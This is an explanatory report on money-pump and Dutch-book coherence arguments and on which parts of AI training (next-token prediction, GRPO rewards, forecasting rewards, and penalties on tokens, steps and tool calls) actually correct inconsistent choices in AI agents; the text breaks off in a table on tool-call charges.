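# What Plays the Role of the Exploiter for Trained and Deployed AI Agents

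## What a coherence argument needs from its exploiter

Coherence arguments in decision theory connect inconsistent choices with avoidable losses. An agent is coherent if one utility function (a number for how much it wants each outcome) and one probability distribution could account for all of its choices. According to these arguments, an incoherent agent would willingly accept each offer in some series and end up worse off than it needed to be. Philosophers and economists developed these arguments to defend expected utility theory, on which a rational agent picks the option with the highest average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability.

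Writers on AI safety later used the same arguments to make predictions. If inconsistency makes an agent worse off, they reasoned, then capable AI systems will tend to lose their inconsistencies and behave more and more like expected utility maximisers. Prediction requires stronger evidence. A philosopher who asks which preferences are rational needs only a possible situation in which the inconsistent agent loses. Anyone predicting what real systems will become has to identify an exploiter in their actual training or use, meaning something that turns an agent's inconsistent choices into a loss. The exploiter need not be a person or gain anything itself.

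### A money pump, penny by penny

A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it with less than it started with and nothing in return. In the standard example, the agent has cyclic preferences, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Suppose it holds A and 100 pence, and would pay more than a penny to exchange any item for one it prefers. A trader then makes three offers.

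| Trade | The agent gives | The agent gets | Why it accepts | Money left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and 1p | C | It prefers C to A | 99p |
| 2 | C and 1p | B | It prefers B to C | 98p |
| 3 | B and 1p | A | It prefers A to B | 97p |

The agent has A again and is three pence poorer. The trader can start over, and after 33 rounds the agent would have A and one penny. Yudkowsky (2017) tells the story with pizza toppings in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* and calls the victim's behaviour a dominated strategy, meaning that another available strategy (here, refusing every offer) does strictly better. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) opens with a version in which a dean charges a job candidate $20 a time to exchange three contracts and has $60 by the time the candidate holds the first contract again.

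The table assumes that the agent treats each offer as the only one it will get. An agent that knows all three offers in advance can do better. It foresees that once it holds B, it will pay to go back to A, so the second trade would lead to A and 97 pence. It would rather have C and 99 pence, so it stops after the first trade, having paid a penny for something it prefers to A. Gustafsson accepts that such foresight blocks the standard pump, and he rearranges the offers to get round it. The trader first asks for a penny to leave the agent with A. If the agent refuses, the trader will offer to swap A for B, and if it refuses again, to swap A for C. Reasoning backwards, the agent expects that it would take C at the last stage. Since it prefers B to C, it would take B at the stage before. Refusing to pay now therefore means ending up with B, and the agent prefers A, less a penny, to B. So it pays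 to keep A, which it could have kept for nothing by turning down all three offers.

A Dutch book is the corresponding trap for beliefs. It is a set of bets, priced at an agent's stated probabilities, that loses the agent money whatever happens. Suppose an agent puts heads at 60% and tails at 70% (Yudkowsky's figures). It will pay 60p for a ticket worth £1 if the coin lands heads and 70p for a ticket worth £1 if it lands tails. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the agent loses 30p either way.

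### From possible losses to predictions about AI

The prediction about AI goes back to *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (Omohundro, 2007). Omohundro's company was trying to build self-improving AI. Earlier theorists had started from axioms that a rational agent ought to accept. Omohundro thought this a weak basis for forecasting, because an AI that came about in some complicated way might not obey anybody's axioms. He therefore restated the axioms in terms of wasted resources. Everything a system does uses space, time, matter and free energy, and a vulnerability is anything that consumes these with no benefit by the system's own standards. His example is an agent that prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley. It drives around the bay, wasting its time and energy, and nobody else gains from this.

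In a talk the following year, *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) added exploiters with interests of their own. Adversaries in an economy have an incentive to find an agent's irrationalities and use them to take its money. In evolution, competing species have a similar incentive to exploit each other's weaknesses, and natural selection then tends to remove those weaknesses. But he noted that both processes create pressure to fix only the weaknesses that competitors are exploiting at the time. He argued that a self-improving AI would go further by searching its own design for every possible vulnerability and removing each one unless the repair took too many resources, and that it would end up as the rational agent of economics. In the paper on which he based the talk, Omohundro (2008) concluded that self-improving systems will try to act approximately as such agents do.

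Yudkowsky reaches a similar conclusion with more qualifications. He grants that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, so even a powerful AI may have circular preferences somewhere. If humans can't find them, the AI will still look coherent to them, and expected utility will be the natural default for describing it.

Katja Grace makes a much weaker claim. In AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), of which she is the primary author, she argues that agents with preferences have an incentive to become more coherent, other things being equal, but that this "coherence force" may often be too weak to matter. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), she names three ways the force could act: the agent may reform itself, the process that produces the agent may favour coherence, or coherent agents may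 have a competitive advantage over incoherent ones.

The most detailed criticism of the stronger prediction comes from the philosopher Adam Bales. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, points out that even an AI which nobody could exploit need not maximise expected utility. The mathematical result behind the prediction is a representation theorem, by which an agent acts as if it maximised expected utility provided that its preferences satisfy four axioms:

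- Completeness: for any two prospects, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: an agent that prefers A to B still does so when both come mixed with the same chance of some third prospect.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B better than C, the agent will give up B for a gamble between A and C when the chance of A is high enough, and will keep B when the chance of C is high enough.

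Gustafsson defends money pumps for completeness, transitivity and independence, though *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) disputes the general claim that theorems of the required kind exist. There is no money pump for continuity. An agent that violates continuity might pay a penny to escape a 10% risk of some terrible outcome, and the same penny to escape a 0.1% risk or any smaller one. This behaviour is strange, but it involves no guaranteed loss. So the step from "AI will avoid exploitation" to "AI will maximise expected utility" has a gap, which one can close only by assuming continuity or settling for a looser model of the agent.

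Bales also worries that concluding that an AI maximises expected utility would not, by itself, let us predict anything about its behaviour. Any behaviour fits some utility function, so we would also need to know what the AI is likely to value.

He also doubts that AI will avoid exploitation. Company boards operate under fierce competition, yet many decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences even when each director's preferences are consistent. With three directors, one pair may prefer X to Y, another pair Y to Z, and another Z to X. Boards still vote this way, presumably because the cycles do little harm in practice or because voting has benefits that outweigh the harm. An AI's developers face a similar trade-off, because time spent making its preferences consistent could instead go towards improving, for example, its understanding of financial markets. Consistency also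 offers limited protection, since fraudsters and people with superior information can exploit a perfectly coherent agent. Bales is prepared to accept that exploitation pushes AI towards expected utility maximisation, especially in situations that it meets often or where exploitation is a serious danger. This is close to Grace's position, and it means that the strength of that pressure depends on which situations the AI actually meets.

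### Four conditions

Taken together, these arguments set four conditions that an exploiter must satisfy before anyone can expect it to make an agent more coherent.

1. It meets the agent in the choices where the inconsistency shows.
2. It arranges the losing sequence, or happens on it.
3. The loss falls on something that counts.
4. The loss leads to correction, meaning a change to the agent, or its removal, that follows from the loss.

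The penny trader deals in A, B and C, the items that the agent ranks in a circle, so he encounters the inconsistency, but many potential exploiters would not. Bales observes that an exploiter has to know the agent's preferences, want to take advantage of them and have the means to do it. If the cycle involves a rare mineral, nobody who lacks that mineral can use the cycle to exploit the agent. Omohundro recalls a male bird that mistook its reflection in a shiny car bumper for a rival and flew at it for hours every day for a month. He argues that if the bird's ancestors had lived among such bumpers, the males that ignored them would have left more offspring, but the ancestors had not, so the weakness survived.

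The order of the offers also matters. If the trader had first offered B to an agent holding A, the agent would have refused and the pump would not have started. The trader has to go round the cycle in the losing direction and, if the agent can see ahead, use the rearranged version. A losing series of offers can also arise by chance. Yudkowsky describes a trader, Alice, who starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She gives 8 apples for 2 oranges, then 1 orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples, and finishes with 5 apples and 1 orange. Nobody needs to have planned this. She loses three apples because she values an orange at four apples in the first trade and at only two or three in the later ones. Gustafsson adds that the exploiter may not rely on knowledge of what is coming that the agent lacks. This restriction is important for judging real cases, because losing to someone better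 informed does not show that a person is inconsistent.

The agent in the table values money, so losing three pence counts as a loss to it. AI Impacts gives a version with an apple, a pear and a quince. The agent wants all of the fruit, so if it could have bought any of it with the money, losing money amounts to losing fruit. The loss counts whether or not the exploiter gains. Yudkowsky suggests that a reader who sees no harm in a penny changing hands should think of the penny as time spent moving pizza slices about, which is lost without anyone else gaining it.

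The remaining requirement is correction, which the example does not meet. The three trades don't change the agent, so it will make the same purchases tomorrow. The trader has no reason to change it either, since he couldn't profit from a coherent agent this way. People who tell the story usually assume that the victim will learn. AI Impacts lists four conditions for the agent to learn without outside help. It must be able to detect the inconsistency, which may lie in a logical relation among many preferences. The realistic chance of loss must be large enough to make the repair a priority. The agent must be able to change its own preferences. It must also treat the loss as a reason to become coherent, when it could equally infer that losing money is good, since it preferred the result of each exchange to what it had before. An outside party with power over the agent, such as its developer,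 might do all this instead.

Omohundro's self-improving AI would meet these requirements by assumption, since it inspects and rewrites itself. Bales finds it unclear whether we should expect AI systems to modify themselves. He also describes a reason why an AI that can remove a cycle might not do so, at least when the repair means building a successor. Suppose an AI with the cycle above trains a successor that prefers A to C instead of C to A. The successor will pay to exchange C for A, which by the original system's preferences means paying for a worse item.

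### Resource pressure and outcome pressure

An exploiter that meets all four conditions changes agents, but the conditions don't determine the direction of the change. To describe that direction, this report defines its own function, S(o, c), which scores how well an agent does. Here o is the outcome and c is the amount of resources spent, whether money, tokens (the units of text that a language model reads and writes) or steps.

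- Resource pressure exists if S falls as c rises while o stays the same.
- Outcome pressure exists if S varies with o while c stays the same.

If S(o, c) = r(o), where r gives different outcomes different values, there is outcome pressure but no resource pressure, because a success counts the same whether it took ten steps or ten thousand. If S(o, c) = r(o) − kc, with k > 0, there are both. If S(o, c) = −c, there is only resource pressure. A score can also treat different ranges of cost differently. For example, cost may make no difference up to a fixed budget, while any run over budget scores zero.

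In the money pump, the agent starts and ends with A, so o has not changed, while c has risen from 0 to 3 pence. Because the agent values money, S(A, 3) is lower than S(A, 0), which creates resource pressure. This does not imply outcome pressure, because deriving that from the agent's own preferences at a fixed cost would require S(A, 0) > S(B, 0) > S(C, 0) > S(A, 0), which no set of numbers satisfies. The classic argument therefore counts against waste but leaves open which of A, B and C the reformed agent will want most. Yudkowsky notes that three pizza toppings have at least six consistent orderings, and that any of them would stop the agent from paying to go in circles.

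Training adjusts a model to raise a score S that its developers chose, so a trained agent loses by their measure, whereas a bookie's victim loses by its own preferences. This means an agent can be coherent and still lose. Grace imagines an AI that values red balls more on Tuesdays than on other days, which is perfectly coherent. But if its owner would refuse to pay $13 for a red ball and the AI pays $15 because it is Tuesday, the two of them could have done better, and the owner has a reason to change the AI. Conversely, an agent with circular preferences loses nothing in training if the circularity never affects the score. AI Impacts concludes that when an outsider does the correcting, it is less clear that coherence adds anything to the outsider's ordinary wish that the agent share the outsider's preferences.

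### Preferences over whole histories

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised an objection to the idea of loss itself. As Grace restates it, the theory of rationality does not limit what an agent may want, so the agent need not care about separate items such as pennies and pizza slices. Someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home ends up back where they started with less money, but the airline has not money-pumped them, because they wanted the trip. An agent might care in the same way about entire histories of the world. It could then regard any sequence of trades as what it wanted, and so not as a loss. Even a creature that lies on the ground and twitches maximises a utility function that gives 1 to whatever it does in each situation and 0 to everything else. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* condenses the argument: any behaviour maximises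 some utility function, and some behaviour is not goal directed, so maximising a utility function does not make an agent goal directed.

In terms of S(o, c), the outcome o for such an agent includes everything it spends. Two histories that differ by a penny are different outcomes, so c can never rise while o stays fixed, and resource pressure cannot apply.

Gustafsson answers a related objection by limiting how finely outcomes can be divided. He counts two outcomes as different only if a rational agent may prefer one to the other, and he argues that it is irrational to care whether one could have had the same A for free. That may settle what a rational agent should want, but a trained system may want something else. Grace's reply fits the prediction better. She accepts the logic but denies that logical possibility is the issue, since coherence can make some kinds of behaviour more likely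 without ruling any out. She adds that whether an agent is coherent depends on the preferences inside it, not on whether an observer can invent a utility function for it. In her example, an assistant offers to buy its user a $5-a-week gym membership, upgrades to a $7 one that includes morning classes, and then saves $1 by limiting the user to evenings. The user now pays $6, a dollar more than at first, for classes they cannot attend. The assistant might have wanted exactly that series of purchases. But if it wants the user to have money and a good membership, and weighs the two differently from one comparison to the next, then it has wasted a dollar by its own standards and has a reason to change.

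Grace expects reform of this kind to leave an agent close to where it started. A creature that is indifferent between a red ball and any number of blue balls from ten to fifteen is more likely to settle on twelve than to acquire a taste for one peculiar sequence of trades. This is a guess, and she limits it to agents that have something like preferences and that can notice the conflict, care about it and act, or whose maker can. She also concedes that nobody knows how strong the force is. It could have acted on humans for hundreds of thousands of years, yet they still choose inconsistently in the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles in which most people's answers fit no single utility function.

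Shah's objection is strongest when the agent judges its own losses. An agent with preferences over whole histories may regard a circular series of purchases as exactly what it wanted. Even if it does, the purchases will lower a developer's score that counts the money, and training will adjust the agent in response.

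## Training on task results alone

The simplest scores developers use in training depend only on results, such as whether the model predicted the next word, solved the problem or finished the task.

A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters, which are written together as θ. Given some text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Its developers choose a loss L(θ), a number that is high when the model does badly, and compute the gradient ∇L(θ), which gives the rate at which a small change in each parameter would raise the loss. Gradient descent moves every parameter a little way in the opposite direction:

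θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Here η is a small step size, and training repeats the step many thousands of times. Nothing in the procedure searches for inconsistencies. Each step adjusts the parameters based on how they affect the loss on the current examples. If an inconsistency doesn't affect that loss, training doesn't push the parameters toward removing it.

### One claim at two prices

Training begins with next-token prediction on human-written text. The loss for each token is −log π, where π is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Averaged over a large body of text, this loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each token follows each context.

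*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) proves that a predictor with this lowest possible loss can still be open to a Dutch book. Suppose two authors wrote equal shares of the text. Author 1 always asserts a certain claim and author 2 always denies it, so each is consistent. They also tend to write in different styles. Author 1 uses style 1 with probability (1 + ρ)/2, and author 2 uses style 2 with the same probability, where ρ measures how strongly style and author go together. If ρ is 0.4, author 1 uses style 1 in 70% of passages and author 2 uses it in 30%. By Bayes' rule, a passage in style 1 then has a 70% chance of being author 1's work. The best possible predictor therefore gives the claim a probability of 0.7 after a prompt in style 1 and 0.3 after a prompt in style 2.

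A bettor can treat these two numbers as prices for a share that pays £1 if the claim is true. He sells one share at 70p in style 1 and buys one at 30p in style 2. If the claim is true, he collects £1 on one share and pays out £1 on the other. If it is false, neither share pays. He keeps 40p either way. The theorem's profit of ρ is likewise for one share each way. Elsewhere the paper limits a bettor to one share in total, bought or sold, so he would trade half a share each way and make 20p, or 0.2 per unit of total stake.

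Training would even push a consistent model towards this position. A model that gives the claim 50% in both styles leaves the bettor nothing to exploit, but its average loss on the claim is 0.693 (using natural logarithms), against 0.611 for the model that gives 70% and 30%. Each prompt adds its own term to the loss and no term contains both answers, so the loss doesn't penalize the disagreement between them. More data would only bring the model closer to 0.7 and 0.3. Dragonevskiy concludes that removing the gap requires an extra loss term that compares answers across contexts.

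Dragonevskiy accepts that the predictor has done nothing irrational, since style is evidence about who is writing. Both numbers are correct as forecasts of what the text will contain. They conflict only when someone uses the model as a source of answers and treats both prompts as the same question, whether the claim is true. The user's choice of wording is then not evidence about the claim, but the training loss contains no information about which wordings a later user will regard as equivalent.

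This is an unreviewed preprint by a single author, who used language models as referees to criticise his drafts. The theorem is easy to check by hand because the proof needs only Bayes' rule and the cancelling of the two shares. Its relevance to real models is less certain, because it concerns the exact optimum for an artificial body of text, and developers train most models further before releasing them. Dragonevskiy found that several small released models give different probabilities for the same claim in different question formats, but he noticed this pattern after the fact and says that matching it to the theorem does not test the theorem.

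### Equal reward, equal advantage

Developers usually follow next-token prediction with reinforcement learning, in which the model makes its own attempts at a task and a reward determines how training changes it. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) shows that imitation and reinforcement learning both multiply ∇log π, the direction in parameter space that makes a given token more likely, by a coefficient. This coefficient is 1 for every token when the model imitates chosen examples, but depends on the reward in reinforcement learning.

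Let a run consist of actions a₁, a₂ and so on, taken in situations s₁, s₂ and so on, and let R be the reward for the whole run. Writing J for the average reward, the policy gradient is:

∇J(θ) = E[ Σₜ (R − b) ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

Training now moves θ along this gradient because it is raising a reward, not lowering a loss. The reward R is compared with a baseline b, and the difference R − b is called the advantage. Subtracting b reduces noise without changing the average update, because the action probabilities always sum to one, so pushing all of them equally has no effect on average.

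*DeepSeekMath* introduced a popular way to choose the baseline, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model attempts the same task G times, and the baseline is the group's average reward:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_G)/G

The original version also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In either version, every token in run i receives the same advantage. According to *DRACO* (2026), a paper on training agents for long tasks, a positive advantage makes each token of the run more likely in its context, a negative one makes it less likely, and an advantage of zero doesn't change its probability.

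For any two runs in a group, Aᵢ − Aⱼ = rᵢ − rⱼ. If their rewards are equal, so are their advantages, no matter how much either run spent along the way. To apply this to a money pump, suppose the agent with cyclic preferences has the task of delivering item A, and the reward is 1 for delivering A and 0 for anything else. The agent makes four attempts.

| Run | What the agent does | Spent | Reward | Advantage |
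|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keeps A and delivers it | 0p | 1 | +0.5 |
| 2 | Trades round the circle 11 times, then delivers A | 33p | 1 | +0.5 |
| 3 | Trades A for C and delivers C | 1p | 0 | −0.5 |
| 4 | Trades A for C and C for B, then delivers B | 2p | 0 | −0.5 |

Training reinforces each of the 33 trades in run 2 just as it reinforces the immediate delivery in run 1. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, describe the same effect in reasoning models, which get the same reward for a correct answer of 50 tokens as for one of 2,000. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, prove the general result for rewards that arrive only at the end and are not discounted for delay. If a run succeeds because of one good step in the middle, the irrelevant preamble and filler get the same credit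 as that step. *TACO* (2026), on agents that call software tools, describes the opposite error, in which a correct call loses credit whenever a later call spoils the answer.

Training on task results alone does not encourage waste. A useless step becomes more likely when it appears in a successful run and less likely when it appears in a failed one. These changes cancel on average if the expected reward after the step is the same as after the alternatives. Training suppresses a step that makes success less likely. If a step makes success more likely, as checking a calculation might, training makes it more common, however many tokens it uses.

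In the four runs, the agent's first trade, A for C, appears once in a successful run and twice in failed ones, so on balance the update discourages the agent from starting the circle of trades. But the last trade, B for A, appears only in that successful run, so the update encourages the agent to finish once it has started. An agent could reach a perfect score by never trading or by always completing the circle. If it settles on completing the circle, every run in the group earns 1, every advantage is zero and learning stops. Mishra and colleagues note that this happens in any group whose rewards are all equal. An agent that never fails its task could therefore remain vulnerable to a money pump.

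Runs with equal advantages don't always get equal updates. The *DeepSeekMath* formula divides each run's contribution by its length, so each token of a correct 2,000-token answer gets one fortieth of the weight of each token in a correct 50-token answer. This slightly favours short successes and weakens the correction of long failures. Other versions divide by the total number of tokens in the group, which removes the difference. Many also clip the update to limit how far it can change a token's probability. *Self-Credit* (2026) observes that clipping can make tokens contribute unequally to the gradient, but it does not credit an action for its contribution to the result.

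### Forecasts graded one at a time

Forecasting gives a more direct test, because a forecaster states probabilities and a Dutch book can measure how far they conflict. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a forecaster from Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model, without rewarding consistency. They used language models to turn news articles into about 52,000 questions with known answers, such as who would become a country's next prime minister, and added about 2,000 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. The model wrote eight answers to each question, and GRPO compared their rewards without dividing by the standard deviation.

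On the news questions, the model gave its best guess and a probability q that the guess was right. The reward was 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one, plus a version of the Brier score, which grades a stated probability against what happened:

- Correct guess: 1 + [1 − (1 − q)²]
- Wrong guess: 0 − q²

If the guess has a true chance p of being right, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating that probability, q = p. On the yes-or-no questions, the reward was the Brier score alone. On the news questions, Chandak and colleagues also tried a reward that depended only on whether the guess was correct. The stated probability then had no effect on the reward, and it became so unreliable that the model scored worse on the Brier measure than if it had always stated zero.

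The consistency test comes from *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024). The model separately answers logically related yes-or-no questions about events up to 2028, and the test measures how much a bettor could be sure of winning from its answers. The table gives the average of this amount, called the arbitrage violation, for five of the ten checks and for all ten together.

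| Check | What consistency requires | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction | "A and B" is no likelier than A or than B, and no less likely than P(A) + P(B) − 1 | 0.016 | 0.004 | −75% |
| Consequence | If A implies B, A is no likelier than B | 0.010 | 0.003 | −67% |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings of A get the same probability | 0.030 | 0.020 | −33% |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.039 | 0.033 | −15% |
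| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.043 | 0.063 | +46% |
| All ten checks | | 0.031 | 0.026 | −15% |

The paper's main text reports a larger improvement, of 44%, but the ten results in its appendix average 15%. On a second, statistical measure of inconsistency, the overall improvement was only 4%, and negation again got worse, by 37%. Some of the starting values were also small, which the percentages don't show. Under Paleka and colleagues' formula for negation, a forecaster who gives 60% both to an event and to its not happening has a violation of about 0.043, and one who gives a little over 62% to each has a violation of 0.063. That rise of 0.020 for negation is bigger than the fall of 0.012 for conjunctions.

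Part of the overall improvement would be expected from better forecasting alone. True probabilities are consistent with each other, so a model that learned to give them would become consistent even if its answers were never compared. In the two-author case, the text gives different answers in different styles, whereas here the same outcome settles both a question and its negation. Paleka and colleagues also found that forecasters with better Brier scores tended to be more consistent, although the strength of the link varied greatly between checks.

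Training can make an imperfect forecaster more accurate but less consistent. Suppose an event has a true probability of 50%, and a model assigns 80% to the event and 20% to its negation. The two answers are consistent, but each is wrong by 30 points. If training moves both to 60%, each is wrong by 10 points and the expected score on both questions goes up, but the answers add up to 120% and a bettor can profit from them.

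The reward does favor going further, but only when the errors on the two questions are added together. With 60% on each, the squared errors add up to 0.52 whether the event happens or not, while 50% on each would give 0.50. Building on earlier work by Predd and colleagues, Dragonevskiy states the general result that moving inconsistent probabilities to the nearest consistent ones improves the total Brier score whatever happens. But this doesn't hold for a model that faces only one of the two questions. If it faces only the first and the event happens, its 60% scores better than the consistent 50%. Chandak and colleagues drew every news question in their training set from a different article and rewarded each answer separately.

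Chandak and colleagues report the rise on negation without explaining it. The format of the training questions may be responsible. Open-ended questions are hard, and in one of their comparison runs the model got only about a fifth of them right, so an honest forecaster would usually give its best guess a low probability. If the model did the same on yes-or-no questions, it might give an event and its negation probabilities that add up to less than 100%. Scaling down all of its probabilities would do much less harm on conjunctions, where consistency sets only upper and lower limits. The model is public, so other researchers could check whether its probabilities for an event and its negation now add up to less than 100%.

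The evidence comes from only one model, compared before and after training, and the consistency scores have no error bars. The negation result has some support from a control run in Dragonevskiy's training experiments, where a smaller model trained only to answer factual questions correctly became no more consistent on negation. Both results suggest that task training can make answers more accurate while leaving, or even creating, contradictions between them.

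### Which inconsistencies lower the score

Training on task results meets the last of the four conditions for an exploiter, correction, more reliably than the penny trader does. In reinforcement learning, a below-average reward directly produces an update that makes the actions taken in that run less likely.

The other conditions hold only for some inconsistencies. First, a training task has to include the choices that reveal the inconsistency. If an agent has cyclic preferences over three suppliers but no task ever offers more than one of them, training won't correct the cycle. Second, because nobody arranges a losing sequence, the agent has to come across one by chance while attempting the task, often enough for the difference in reward to stand out from the noise. Finally, the loss has to lower the reward. If an agent keeps switching between two designs for a program, training will make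 the switching rarer if the agent submits half of each design and fails its tests, but not if it still submits a working program.

Task reward therefore removes inconsistencies that lower the score within a training episode, which is one attempt at one task. It does not penalize a detour that leaves the result unchanged, or disagreement between answers given in separate episodes. Such disagreement shrinks only as far as the individual answers improve, which may be why the forecaster became more consistent on most checks but less consistent on negation.

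An outcome-only reward is the case S(o, c) = r(o). It creates outcome pressure but no resource pressure, apart from any small bias from dividing by length. In practice, training also limits response length. Chandak and colleagues capped each response at 8,192 tokens, and a model that reaches such a cap before giving its answer fails the task. Wasted tokens therefore affect the reward only near the cap, unless the developers add a length penalty or discount later rewards. Next-token prediction also creates outcome pressure, but towards matching the training text, including any contradictions between its authors.

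In both cases, the pressure on outcomes comes from the developers' choice of reward or training text, and it would exist even if the model had been consistent from the start. The money pump argument predicts pressure against waste, but a reward based only on outcomes puts no more pressure to change on the agent in run 2 than on the one in run 1.

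## Training that charges for tokens, tool calls and steps

A reward for results alone does not discourage waste, but developers have their own reasons to dislike it. Every token takes computing time, and reasoning models often overthink, writing far more than a question needs. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) split a model's reasoning into steps and measured how much each one raised the model's probability for the correct answer. Most steps raised it little or not at all, and only 4% made a large difference.

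The usual remedy is to put a price on length. Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, give the standard reward:

- Correct answer: 1 − kc
- Wrong answer: 0

Here c is the number of tokens and k is a constant. If k is 0.0001, a correct answer earns 0.95 when it takes 500 tokens and 0.80 when it takes 2,000, so training now favours the shorter one. k has to be small because a correct answer of more than 1/k tokens (here 10,000) would earn less than a wrong one. Developers can penalise tool calls or steps in the same way.

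*To Think or Not to Think* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, used a length penalty when it trained Kimi 1.5. The experiments below use open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They show how penalizing tokens, tool calls or steps affects a model, but not how often the largest developers do this.

### Prices built into the training method

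Length can also be costly when the reward has no term for it. One cause is discounting, which multiplies the reward by a factor γ, slightly below 1, for every step that passes before it arrives. Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, show that when γ is close to 1 the expected reward is approximately

p × [1 − (1 − γ)(L − 1)]

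where p is the chance of success and L is the average length of a successful run. If γ is close enough to 1, the discount only breaks ties. The best policy (way of acting) is then the one most likely to succeed and, among equally successful policies, the one that succeeds soonest.

A heavier discount can favour speed over success. Suppose one policy always succeeds after 100 steps, and another succeeds 90% of the time after 50. With a discount factor of γ = 0.999, they are worth 0.905 and 0.856, so the more reliable policy scores higher. Lowering γ to 0.99 changes the values to 0.366 and 0.545, which reverses the ranking.

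Ayoub and colleagues trained four models with a discount on only the reasoning, and for each they reported the setting that shortened answers most without lowering accuracy during training. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, answers from the seven-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B went from 218 tokens to 170 while accuracy stayed at 91%. When the discount covered the whole response instead, accuracy on GSM8K fell by half a point to a point, because the model sometimes left out tags that the automatic checker needed or dropped zeros from long numbers. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports that with a heavier discount on correctness, a model quickly gave up on approaches that did not seem to lead straight to an answer. Discounting is common elsewhere in reinforcement learning, but *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) notes that standard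 training on human feedback had not used it.

A cap on response length, by contrast, penalises length only when a run nears the cap. Some developers deliberately tighten the cap. ThinkPrune, which the survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes, truncates and penalises any output that exceeds a strict limit. Peng and colleagues tested a 1.5-billion-parameter model on four benchmarks. After training with a 4,000-token limit, its average answer fell from 6,612 tokens to 4,590, and its average accuracy rose from 65.0% to 66.7%.

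The original GRPO update divides by run length, which favours short successes and long failures. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues that this bias may partly explain why the answers of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, kept getting longer during training, a trend that many people had attributed to improving reasoning. Removing the division made wrong answers on test benchmarks much shorter. According to *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026), the bias has little effect in GRPO, where successes and failures roughly balance, but a stronger one under a newer update rule called GSPO, where successes dominate the updates and answers keep getting shorter.

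### A useless loop and a useful check

Suppose an agent goes through a useless three-step loop before finishing its task, such as trading A for C, C for B and B for A. If steps carry no penalty, its reward is 1. Counting only these three extra steps, a discount of 0.99 per step reduces the reward to 0.99³, or about 0.970, and a penalty of 0.05 per step on correct answers reduces it to 1 − 0.15 = 0.85.

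Now suppose another agent spends three steps checking its work, which raises its chance of success from 80% to 90%.

| Reward rule | Success, no extra steps | Success after the loop | Average reward without the check | Average reward with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No price | 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Discount of 0.99 per step | 1 | 0.970 | 0.80 | 0.873 |
| Charge of 0.05 per step | 1 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.765 |

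The check is penalized exactly as much as the loop. It is still worth making under the discount, but under the charge the agent earns more by skipping it, even though it catches half of the agent's mistakes. The check would have to raise the success rate to just over 94% to be worth making under the charge. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (Zeng, You and colleagues, 2026) states a general rule that, when a charge applies to every answer, an extra action is worth taking only if the increase in the chance of success, multiplied by the reward for success, exceeds the charge for that action.

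Under this charge, training discourages the loop. If half of a group's runs go round the loop and the rest finish directly, their rewards after the charge are 0.85 and 1, and their advantages are −0.075 and +0.075, so each trade in the loop becomes less likely. Because the loop adds nothing to the chance of success, any positive charge is enough to reduce it. Useful checks start to disappear only when the charge for them exceeds what they add to the chance of success.

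But this training penalizes the agent for its steps, whatever led it to take them. A loop incurs the same penalty whether it comes from cyclic preferences or from the agent forgetting what it has already done. Training adds no penalty for cyclic preferences that never lead the agent to trade, or for a contradiction between two separate answers if a consistent pair would have been just as long.

### Charging for tool calls

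Zeng and colleagues studied tool overuse, their term for needless tool calls, in language models that could run Python code while solving mathematics problems. On grade-school questions that a model got right at least half the time without tools, models still made 0.93 calls per question on average.

Zeng and colleagues first trained models on worked examples, then used reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer. During the second stage, Qwen2.5-7B went from 2.2 to 6.8 calls per problem on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult school competition. They conclude that rewarding results encourages overuse. Their own rule suggests a narrower reading, that when calls are free, any call that raises the chance of success even slightly is worth making. Some of the calls were probably useful, since the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 10% to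 40% over the whole course of training.

Zeng and colleagues then continued training with a penalty for each call. A correct answer earned 1, minus 0.05 per call, and a wrong answer earned −1. The 7-billion-parameter model's average number of calls during training fell from 6.83 to 2.77. The table compares the final models, with the average number of calls in brackets.

| Test | Reward for results only | With the charge |
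|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 92.3% (2.2) | 92.4% (0.3) |
| AIME 2024 | 40.0% (4.5) | 35.8% (2.3) |
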